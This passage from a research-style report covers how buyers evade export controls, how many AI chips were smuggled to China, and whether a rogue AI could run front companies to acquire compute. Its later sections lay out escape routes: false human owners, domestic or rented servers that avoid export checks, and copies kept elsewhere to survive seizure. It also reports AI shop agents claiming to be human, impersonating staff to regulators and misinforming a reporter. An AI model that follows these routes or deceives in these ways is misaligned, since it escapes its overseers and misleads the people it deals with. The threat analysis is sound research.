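| Qiang Hu, pressure transducers | 2007 | May 2012 | About 5 years |
| Reza Dindar, sonar parts | 2011 | August 2014 | About 3 years |
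| Greg Lui, AI servers | January 2024 | September 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
| English, Kelly and Zheng, AI servers | October 2023 | March 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Hao Global, AI chips | October 2024 | December 2025 | 1 year 2 months |
| Janford Realtor, AI chips | October 2024 | November 2025 | 1 year 1 month |

A case may continue long after the charge. Panama arrested Dindar only in 2025. The $170 million order took more than two years to lead to an arrest, even though the sellers themselves reported it, and English placed his second order during that time.

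The AI chip cases look faster partly because they are recent. The controls on these chips date from October 2022, so no case about them could yet have taken more than about four years, and the slow ones are still secret. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who handles such cases, told Gerut in May 2026 that investigations then under way would probably not lead to charges for several years.

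## How much do controls stop, and what do they cost the buyer?

Governments can count arrests and seizures, but these totals are a poor measure of how well controls work, which depends on what happens to the buyer. Suppose the missile workshop wants forty vacuum gauges, which honest customers buy for $1,200 each. Controls might block fifteen of the gauges, raise the price to $1,800 each, delay delivery by four months, or put Osprey Laboratory Supplies out of this business for good, so that the workshop has to recruit another front company. People who argue about sanctions often confuse these four effects, but each can occur without the others. For example, a control might double the price without blocking any gauges.

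### How much Russia still gets

The best data on quantity concern Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that its imports of goods on the Common High Priority List fell by more than half, even though its arms factories need more of them than before. The real fall in value is probably smaller, because the figure relies on trading partners' reports, which miss some trade. When Risinger and Hilgenstock compared these reports with records of individual transactions, they found meaningful underreporting, with China and Hong Kong as two important sources. But prices also rose, so the number of items Russia imported fell by more than their value.

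An earlier study by the same institute, based on the transaction records themselves, found that imports of battlefield goods dropped sharply after the invasion but by 2023 were only 10% below their pre-invasion level, while imports of other components were down 29%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*. The Russian records for later years are incomplete, so researchers cannot simply repeat the calculation for 2025.

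*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much Russia would have imported without the bans. It uses Russian customs records up to the end of 2023 to compare banned goods with goods that nobody had banned, before and after the invasion. The method assumes that imports of the two groups would otherwise have moved together, as they had before the war. Direct imports of banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55% relative to the comparison group. Imports of the same kinds of goods from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by 138% from a smaller base. Overall, Russia imported 27% less of the banned goods, so the new routes made up for about half of the loss. About two-thirds of the extra trade through friendly countries was in goods made in countries that had banned their sale.

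Only a little of this went through Russia's smaller neighbours. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) studied exports from the European Union and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. By the end of 2022, the extra exports of sanctioned goods to these countries equalled about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The share was rising, and it was much higher for more than 200 product codes. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), by the same economists, describes a simple trick that contributed, in which the exporter names a buyer in a neighbouring country and sends the goods across Russia, but they never arrive.

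Controls seem to have been least effective for the goods that governments most wanted to stop. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief from the French economic institute CEPII, compared Russia's imports in 2021 and 2023 product by product. Suppliers in countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the lost imports for 37% of sanctioned products, but for 73% of those on the Common High Priority List. Egorov and colleagues likewise found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers relevant to Russian weapons. One reason may be that Russia was building far more weapons and so needed more of these parts. It might have bought even more without the controls, and the comparison with unbanned goods can't fully correct for that.

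### What Russia pays

Russia's suppliers know that it has few alternatives. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, found that the price of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. According to *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025), the median price of such goods from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for exports from other countries. Chinese sales of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in value but fell by 13% in number, so the price per bearing roughly doubled.

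Other studies give figures from no increase at all to a price four times the normal one.

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia and China's other customers pay China for listed goods | Russia paid about 300% more in 2025 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all its suppliers for listed goods, and the world price | Less than 50% more for most of the war |
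| Emlinger and Lefebvre | The same listed product from the same country without sanctions, sold to Russia and to others | Russia's price rose by 122% |
| Korhonen and Simola | Chinese prices to Russia for sanctioned goods, 2021 and 2024 | Up 87% |
| Egorov and colleagues | Value per kilogram of banned and unbanned goods, from all countries | No extra rise for banned goods |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose a Chinese factory sells a bearing to most customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, while the world average is $3. Russia pays 300% more than the factory's other customers, but only a third more than the world price. If Russia used to buy German bearings at $4, it pays the same as before, though it may now be getting a worse bearing. The real figures fit this example. Before the war, imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost Russia 78%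 more on average than the same kinds of goods from elsewhere.

The 300% figure calls for some caution. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions of the same goods. Customs codes are broad, and Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes and warn that the results depend heavily on how one treats outliers and averages. The premium over world prices also seems to have shrunk in recent months.

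Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in Russian import prices to sellers' margins, but their figures for the listed goods show a different pattern. Sellers in countries without sanctions raised their prices for these goods by about 45%, and the gap between the seller's declared price and the price at the Russian border widened by 53%. Together these give the 122% rise (1.45 × 1.53 = 2.22). The brief treats the gap as freight and insurance, but it comes from comparing two countries' customs declarations, so it may also include a middleman's cut.

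How much a mark-up matters depends on what the buyer is buying. At a 122% mark-up, one of the $2.65 microcontrollers that Russia ordered in 2022 would cost $5.88. If all 98 foreign components in a Geran-4 drone had the same price and mark-up, the drone would cost about $320 more to build. Mark-ups add far more to the cost of an AI server. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists one Chinese broker who resold $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, and another who resold $50 million worth for $103 million. On a server that normally costs $281,000, those mark-ups of 28% and 106% would add roughly $80,000 and $300,000.

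### How long the delay lasts

New routes to Russia opened within months. Chupilkin and colleagues found that new supplies from China and Turkey took two to four months to start arriving. In the customs records that Egorov and colleagues used, Russia's imports from friendly countries began to rise one to two months after the first ban on a product. Iran's order for pressure transducers moved at a similar pace, and the first thirty reached Hong Kong less than three months after the request.

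Russian firms whose prewar imports included goods that were later banned lost about 14% of their revenue relative to other firms, and the loss was as large in 2023 as in 2022. Firms in science and technology lost about 18%. The affected firms also won 31% less in government contracts by value. Either they could not find the goods they needed, or the replacements were worse or too expensive.

Even a short delay matters to AI developers because the computing power needed for a leading model has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate it doubles about every six months, so a cluster that arrives six months late is about half as large relative to the biggest training runs. But smugglers can be quick too. The United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025. By July, smugglers had brought in more than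 $1 billion worth of AI chips, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Tommy Shad English and his partners, however, spent about six months on two orders and got nothing.

### Closed networks and undetected ones

There are no good figures on how many networks close permanently. Researchers would need to list the networks operating in some year and check how many were still buying five years later, but they only have a list of the networks that investigators found. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. India's sales of electronics to Russia collapsed within weeks of the American warning to its banks, and Risinger and Hilgenstock report that similar warnings changed behaviour in Central Asia. But Baoxia Liu's group allegedly kept buying for Iran for three years after OFAC sanctioned one of its companies.

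The same gap distorts the evidence from the cases, since the known networks are mostly the ones that failed. If investigators caught 40 of 100 new shell companies like Larkmere Trading and 10 of 100 established firms like Osprey, all buying for hidden customers, new shells would make up four out of five front companies in the court files but only half of the 200. A researcher reading those files might also conclude that smugglers are careless with their messages, because many of the 50 were caught through careless messages.

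Court files also leave out most orders that sellers refused, as they do for Iran's networks, so nobody can work out from them what share of attempts fail.

### Estimating the smuggled AI chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling to China. It adds up the known cases, then scales up the total to try to account for undetected ones. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as more than one H100.

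The first step is a list of twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. The diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Both figures are disputable, because the list counts all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases from Supermicro as diverted, and the suspicions about Megaspeed are unproven.

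Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed. It then subtracts roughly another fifth because some reports may be wrong.

The next step is to estimate the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators and journalists have noticed. The middle value is about 25%, which would mean that three chips went unnoticed for every one on the list. The report gives the likely range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. The middle value draws partly on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes his earlier shipments. One weakness of the comparison with tax evasion is that tax authorities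 can audit people at random to see how much they normally miss, and nobody has done that with exported AI servers.

A simulation that draws at random from these ranges many times gives a middle estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Working backwards, a quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the discounts remove more than half of the original 282,000. This is approximate because the simulation multiplies whole ranges, not their middle values, but it is enough to show what happens when the detection rate changes.

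| Detection rate | Total smuggled, if 130,000 of the known H100-equivalents reached China | Share of China's compute | Total smuggled, if all 282,000 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 52% | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 | 30% | 1,128,000 |
| 50% | 260,000 | 18% | 564,000 |
| 80% | 162,500 | 12% | 352,500 |

The shares rest on the assumption that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or its own production. That figure is derived from Epoch AI's remark that the known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of that amount. On the same evidence, smuggled chips could make up anywhere from an eighth to more than half of China's compute.

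A second estimate is based on the number of sellers inside China, where trading in restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, which it puts at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each one handles in a year, which it puts at 204 to 12,000. After adding an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, it estimates a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

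Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, or roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time. It excludes chips that Chinese firms rented abroad. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because averaging tends to cancel out errors, but this only works if the errors are unrelated. Here they may not be, because both estimates rely heavily on what journalists found, and five of the twelve known diversions also appear among the evidence for the resale market.

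### The other estimates

Forecasts made before large-scale smuggling began were much lower. In a 2023 study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected thousands to tens of thousands of chips to be smuggled each year. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the study called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended that figure into 2025.

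| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close. The totals in the last column differ more because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models, such as the B200. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS. CNAS's 90% interval for 2024 alone runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

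### Are the controls futile?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that controls on hardware are futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it trained the model on H20 chips, which US rules then allowed it to buy and which offer about three-quarters of an H100's performance. It made up for some of the difference with software, for instance by storing numbers with fewer digits and splitting the model across many chips. Tencent also released the model's code, so the researchers could check which hardware it was written for. The code used a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia's older chips lack, and a form of direct data transfer that Nvidia limits to its data-centre chips. This evidence ruled out most chips but could not distinguish a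 permitted H20 from a restricted A100.

They also found mentions of restricted chips in the company's own publications. Tencent reported using A100s for an image model, and researchers connected with Tencent used eight H100s for a video-game model.

This is good evidence that a capable developer can do without the best chips, but much weaker evidence of smuggling. Buying an H20 was legal, so Hunyuan-Large mostly shows that the US government set its performance limit too high for its own purpose. Tencent could have bought its A100s before October 2022, and eight H100s fit in one server. Gupta and colleagues did not estimate how many chips reached China illegally.

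Supporters of controls argue that they raise the buyer's costs and limit its scale. CNAS wrote in 2023 that even if Chinese laboratories could smuggle enough chips for large-scale training, enforcement would make them spend more to keep up. It hoped to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but every later estimate is far above that. CFR argues that a leading developer needs both very good chips and very many of them. Epoch AI's figures partly support this view. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, China has only about 9% of the world's total. American controls are not the only reason, since China itself restricted imports of the H20 in 2025.

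Neither side has shown how many chips Chinese firms would have bought without the controls. The smuggling estimates cover the chips that got through, not those the controls kept out. The resale prices are some indirect evidence of a shortage, because buyers would probably not have paid 28% or 106% extra if they could easily have got the same chips elsewhere. A shortage matters less to a buyer who needs only a few chips, since anyone looking for eight H100s in Shenzhen could choose from dozens of dealers. Large orders were much rarer. Of the twelve diversions on Epoch AI's list, only those attributed to Supermicro's employees and to Megaspeed involved more than about 10,000 chips.

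## Could an AI set up and run a front company?

Every front company in these cases, from Racy System Integration in Shanghai to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, had people behind it. An AI system without such people would need the law to allow a company with no human in control, or at least the authorities not to notice. It would also need a registrar and a bank to accept its papers, and it would have to do the daily work of a business, such as finding suppliers, answering their questions and paying them on time.

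### Can a company exist with nobody in control?

According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained how software could run a company under existing American law. Bayern noted that software can hold and spend Bitcoin without a bank or a human account holder, so it can trade in practice, but it can't legally own a server or sue a customer. He proposed putting the software inside a limited liability company (LLC), which is a legal person and can do both.

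An LLC's owners, called members, run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that the state does not normally see. Suppose a programmer forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and gives the company some money and a server. Then she resigns as a member. The company still has its property, and its operating agreement still leaves every decision to the program.

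Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, explained why the agreement could be binding. People can make a contract depend on anything they can observe, such as a published price index, so they can also make it depend on a program's output. He argued that current law already allowed all this.

The weakest step is the programmer's resignation. The model LLC statute that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without members. The argument works only if the operating agreement can override this rule, and a court might not agree that it can. But the programmer could also stay as a member with no power. Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. He adds that courts generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to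 its internal affairs. If one jurisdiction allows LLCs without members, they can probably operate in others.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, reports that critics expect courts to find some way to stop this. They argue that his reading strays too far from legal experience, that judges will be afraid of robots taking over, or that the law exists to promote human rights. He rejects these objections. They are predictions about judges, and they would matter most to a company that had to go to court to enforce a contract, which a front company would try to avoid.

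Agency law decides when one party's acts bind another. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that both the principal and the agent must be persons. The LLC is a legal person but the program is not, so if the program orders 27 servers, the law would probably have to treat it as the company's tool, like a fax machine. That treatment works less well when nobody in the company is using the tool.

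LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that software can control companies and considers it dangerous. Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. A human owner can go to prison, while a company with nobody behind it can lose only its assets. He names four weaknesses in company law:

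- Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, as well as American LLCs.
- A company can move quickly from one legal system to another.
- Governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones software controls.
- Jurisdictions compete for company registrations, and a strict one would lose business to the others.

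The last point is the most pessimistic, because it implies that no single government could fix the problem, but it is also the easiest to overstate. A government that wants registration fees also wants banks and suppliers elsewhere to accept the companies it registers, and those banks and suppliers can refuse. BIS has already made companies at eight Hong Kong addresses less useful without any change to Hong Kong law.

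*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The aim is to make it possible, in law, to tell one AI from another and to link each AI's actions to the people responsible for it. This might help with AI agents whose owners are willing to register them, but a rogue AI would have little reason to choose an A-corp over an ordinary company with a false owner.

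### What the firms that sell companies ask

Most buyers of shell companies use a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for a fee. International standards require these firms to identify each company's real owner. In 2011 and 2012, three political scientists tested whether they did.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's team sent more than 7,400 e-mails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, asking for untraceable companies. They posed as 21 invented customers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some seemed harmless, while others looked like corrupt officials, money launderers or terrorist financiers.

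Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Some of the firms that did not reply may have been turning the customer down, so the share of all providers willing to break the rules was lower.

The stated risk changed the answers less than the rules intend, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

| What the e-mail suggested | How providers responded |
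|---|---|
| Corruption | Fewer replied, but those that did were less likely to ask for certified documents |
| Terrorist financing | Fewer replied, and fewer offered an untraceable company |
| An offer to pay extra for secrecy | Far fewer asked for certified documents |
| A reminder of the rules and penalties | No improvement |

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) also reports that providers in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than those in rich OECD countries, possibly because havens had been under international pressure for years. A buyer who wanted to stay hidden therefore had more reason to use an ordinary firm in a rich country than one on a Caribbean island.

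The experiment is close to what an AI would do, because the customers existed only as names and e-mails. A language model could write those e-mails today. But the researchers asked only for offers, so the results show what providers said they would require, not whether they would have completed a sale. The replies are also more than a decade old, and many countries have tightened their rules since.

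The same three researchers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, later tested banks. For *Banking bad?* (2024), they formed real shell companies and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Again, some of the companies looked like corruption, terrorism or tax risks and others looked innocent. Banks are supposed to take a "risk-based approach", asking more of customers who look more dangerous. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that banks and other providers were still accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime.

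However, both experiments measured only how willing firms were to begin the process. After an encouraging reply, a bank still has to collect and review documents before it opens an account, and a company with a plausible first e-mail can fail at that stage.

### Who has to name the owner

A register of beneficial owners is meant to tell investigators who owns a company even if the firm that formed it never asked. The United States created one under the Corporate Transparency Act, then exempted American companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it already held on Americans (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*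 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026).

Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury says the change spares millions of law-abiding businesses a burden without compromising national security. But several of these procurement networks used domestic shell companies. Boris Livshits created 16 of them to buy goods for Russia, and Alan Hao Hsu bought AI chips through one in Houston. A new company like Hsu's would not have to tell FinCEN who owned it.

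European countries still keep registers of companies' beneficial owners. The EU requires its members to do so, although its highest court ended general public access in November 2022. A 2024 EU regulation sets common rules for identifying owners and is due to apply from July 2027. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and in November 2025 it began phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and owners.

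A form that asks for a human owner or director is an obstacle for Bayern's company without members, which has no truthful name to enter, but less so for a company like Larkmere Trading that has hired a stranger to appear on its papers. An AI that wanted to hide would therefore probably do better with an ordinary false owner than with a company without members, though it would then depend on that person.

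### How AI systems have done as shopkeepers

Companies have let AI agents run several small businesses in public. These trials give some idea of how well the agents handle suppliers, money and staff, but not of whether an AI could stay hidden, because the trials are lawful and the businesses' owners are known.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had a version of the Claude model, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be human. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which Claudius rarely had a losing week and reliably found suppliers, set workable prices and completed sales.

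Much of the improvement came from procedure, as the staff made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. The new agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

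Claudius remained easy to fool. Employees persuaded it that one of them had been elected chief executive, and it nearly agreed to a type of onion contract that US law has banned since 1958. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful.

Andon Labs then opened a real store, Andon Market, in San Francisco. It gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Good Morning America reported that, early on, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000, while the rent was about $7,500 a month. The store had still not made a profit in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*) and was still losing money in September (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*).

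A café in Stockholm had similar trouble under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which went on one-time setup costs. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and sent suppliers several e-mails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes (Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer, objects that such trials waste the time of people who never agreed to take part.

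A front company's money comes from the hidden buyer, so it doesn't have to attract customers or make a profit. It does have to find a seller, write believable e-mails, pay invoices and arrange transport. The agents were good at finding sellers, and writing was never their main difficulty. On this evidence, the shops' losses give little reason to think an AI couldn't run a front company.

Consistency is a better test. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it and let an employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts until Andon Labs told it to search its memory. It also falsely told a reporter that the store sold tea, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A front company has to tell the same story about its customer for months, to a salesman, a bank and perhaps an auditor. Lenovo's compliance staff asked Hsu who the end user was. An agent that gave a different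 answer each time would soon lose the sale.

The agents were not always honest with officials, either. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in e-mails to city regulators. Nothing suggests a plan to deceive, but the e-mails gave the regulators false information, much as false end-use statements do.

These results will soon be out of date. Stronger models have come out since the trials began, and better record-keeping tools could stop even the existing models from forgetting their policies. The easily fooled shopkeeper may also be a poor guide to a rogue AI, which would not be trying to please its customers.

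### What the replication tests measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests more directly whether AI models could operate without human control. Its RepliBench tests cover the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, including obtaining computing power and its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), starting copies on new machines and keeping them running.

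The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, in which they obtain money and computing power. Those steps include passing identity checks at financial services. The models struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access to those machines.

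The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078). At 90% per step, it would complete them 59% of the time, so moderate progress on each step could raise the overall success rate substantially. These figures assume one try at each step, and a model that could retry failed steps would do better.

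The institute also found no evidence of models trying to replicate on their own initiative. Its tests covered models released up to October 2025, and AI development has continued for more than a year since then.

### Where a person is still needed

In all three businesses, people did the work that needed a body or a legal identity.

| Task | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the shop | Luna claimed to have signed the lease | Andon Labs signed it, and the law required a human and a notary |
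| Hiring | Luna and Mona chose the staff | Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff |
| Firing | Luna recommended it after a prompt | Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out |
| Buying stock | Claudius compared suppliers and prices | Staff checked every purchase before payment |
| Handling goods | Placed orders | Workers delivered the goods, stacked shelves and made coffee |

Andon Labs and Anthropic chose some of these arrangements as safeguards. Anthropic did not let Claudius pay for anything itself, although Luna has a corporate card. Andon Labs employs the workers so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, according to Fortune (2026). A rogue AI would not keep these safeguards, but it would still need somebody to sign a document before a notary, open a door to a delivery driver and show an inspector round a warehouse.

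In-person trust is harder for an AI to replace than a signature. Cheng had to win over Wang Ping face to face, and Company-1 needed people on site to stage its dummy servers. A small order of parts from a website may need no meeting, and Hossein Akbari bought from Chinese suppliers under invented names. People are needed more when the order is worth more or the seller is more suspicious.

An AI could try to hire the people a front company needs. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for tasks, had more than 776,000 sign-ups within weeks of its launch, according to platform figures cited by JURIST. That figure doesn't measure completed jobs, and most of the agents work for a company or developer who can be held to account. But the site makes it normal for workers to take instructions from software without meeting a customer, so a request from an AI with no owner might not seem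 strange.

If an AI hired people to help, police could find them, as they can find the Americans who host laptops for North Korea's remote workers. A helper may know very little, but will have an address, a payment record and the messages that gave the instructions.

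## What does the record predict for a rogue AI buying chips or servers?

North Korea's remote programmers escaped arrest because a government protected them. A rogue AI that tried to get computing power through companies would lack that protection unless a government chose to provide it.

Governments have rarely stopped a determined buyer with money from getting at least some controlled hardware. That is a reason to worry, though it's less clear whether the same would hold for a rogue AI. Servers have to stay plugged in somewhere, so police can seize them, unlike the parts that reached Iran. But most of the checks that caught chip smugglers concern exports, and an AI might never need to export anything.

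### Buyers who keep trying

Iran got almost 1,200 pressure transducers out of Massachusetts, and Chinese buyers probably got hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chips. The evidence from Russia is stronger, because it comes from customs records for the whole country and doesn't depend on which networks investigators happened to catch. Russia still imported about 73% as much of the banned goods as it would have without the bans.

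Individual orders can fail completely. Tommy Shad English and his partners placed two orders for AI servers and got nothing. A buyer can overcome such failures by trying again. If sellers and officials stopped three out of every four orders, a buyer who placed five would still have a 76% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.763).

This assumes that one failure doesn't affect the next attempt, which is roughly true for a ministry in Tehran with several unconnected brokers but would be less true for a rogue AI. Nvidia and Supermicro both reported English's group, and a report that the customer was an AI would probably bring in far more investigators than one about three resellers.

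### What the states had

| What the states had | How it helped them | What a rogue AI would have |
|---|---|---|
| Territory where American police cannot make arrests | Iran refused to hand over Jamili, and Livshits is in Russia | Copies on computers in one or more countries, most of them within reach of some police force |
| A treasury | North Korea paid brokers from coal earnings already in China | Whatever it could earn or steal |
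| Staff whom the state could pay, promote or punish | North Korean managers lived in Chinese cities for years | Copies of itself, and people it hired |
| Time | Liu's group allegedly bought for Iran for 13 years | Unknown, perhaps only until someone noticed that it was missing |

The first row matters most. American agents did not reach the hidden customer in any of the state cases. They arrested brokers, closed companies and seized goods, but the ministry or laboratory that wanted them found another broker. If police seize a rogue AI's servers, they may have reached the customer itself, and the AI survives only if it has copies running or stored elsewhere.

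Staff is the one row where the AI may be better off. Copies of a model could write to hundreds of sellers at once without asking for a commission, and none could shorten a prison sentence by testifying against the others, as Hsu's plea agreement may have helped him do. But Anthropic found that its two shopkeeping agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model, so a question that exposed one copy might expose the rest. A seized server might also contain the AI's records, from which investigators could learn more than from a human witness.

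### Servers have to stay plugged in

Once the transducers had arrived in Tehran, American agents could not seize them. A server that a rogue AI bought would need a room, power, cooling, an internet connection and someone to replace failed parts. The AI would have to deal with a landlord and pay an electricity bill. If the room was in the United States or a country that cooperates with it, police could get a warrant and seize the machines.

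The closest precedent is the laptop farms, which the North Korean workers made smaller and more numerous to limit their losses in raids. An AI could spread its servers out in the same way and still run copies of a model in separate buildings. But this would make it harder to train a large new model, which requires thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly.

Even if police can find a server, they may not find it soon. In the AI chip cases with known dates, one to three years passed between the first known deal and the first charge or arrest. But investigators in those cases were building a criminal case that would stand up in court, which takes more evidence than switching off a machine.

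A rogue AI would find chips easier to rent than to buy, but rented chips would also be easier to lose. A renter needs no building and can start within hours, but the provider can close the account just as quickly. A buyer has to find a seller, a site and people to install the machines. Once installed, though, the machines are much harder to switch off from a distance.

### Checks an AI might never meet

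A company in Texas that buys servers for a building in Texas needs no export licence. Alan Hao Hsu got his first order past Lenovo's compliance staff by falsely claiming that the end user was in the United States. A rogue AI using a Houston warehouse could truthfully say that its servers were in the United States, and would have to lie only about who controlled the company.

Most of the known smugglers ran into trouble because they were exporting. Agents detained Hsu's chips as they were leaving the country, and the chip designer could not confirm English's customer in Thailand. A domestic buyer would have faced neither check.

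Someone who rents chips receives no shipment. The licence rule of November 2026 covers some rentals abroad, but it targets Chinese firms. An AI that rented through a company in Ohio or Portugal would not obviously fall under it.

Some checks don't depend on goods crossing a border. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker, "William", whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips among those smuggled, so the inspection apparently did not stop the deal. But a buyer without a working data centre would have struggled to pass it. Banks also question domestic customers, and a company with no visible income that pays millions of dollars for computing should draw their attention.

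### The people an AI would still need

Many of the networks came apart through human partners, such as Cheng with his stored chats and Chapman with her labelled laptops.

The court files exaggerate this weakness because they cover only the networks that investigators caught. Liu and Amidi allegedly worked for more than ten years and four years respectively, and police have arrested neither. But both were in countries that would not extradite them, and an AI that kept servers in America would need helpers there, whom police could arrest.

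Buying servers creates far more of this work than renting them. An owner needs someone to sign a lease, receive pallets and let in an electrician. A renter may need only an account and a way to pay. A company with a bank account needs a person's name on its papers, though the name may be false. The smallest rentals might therefore involve no partner who could knowingly expose the AI.

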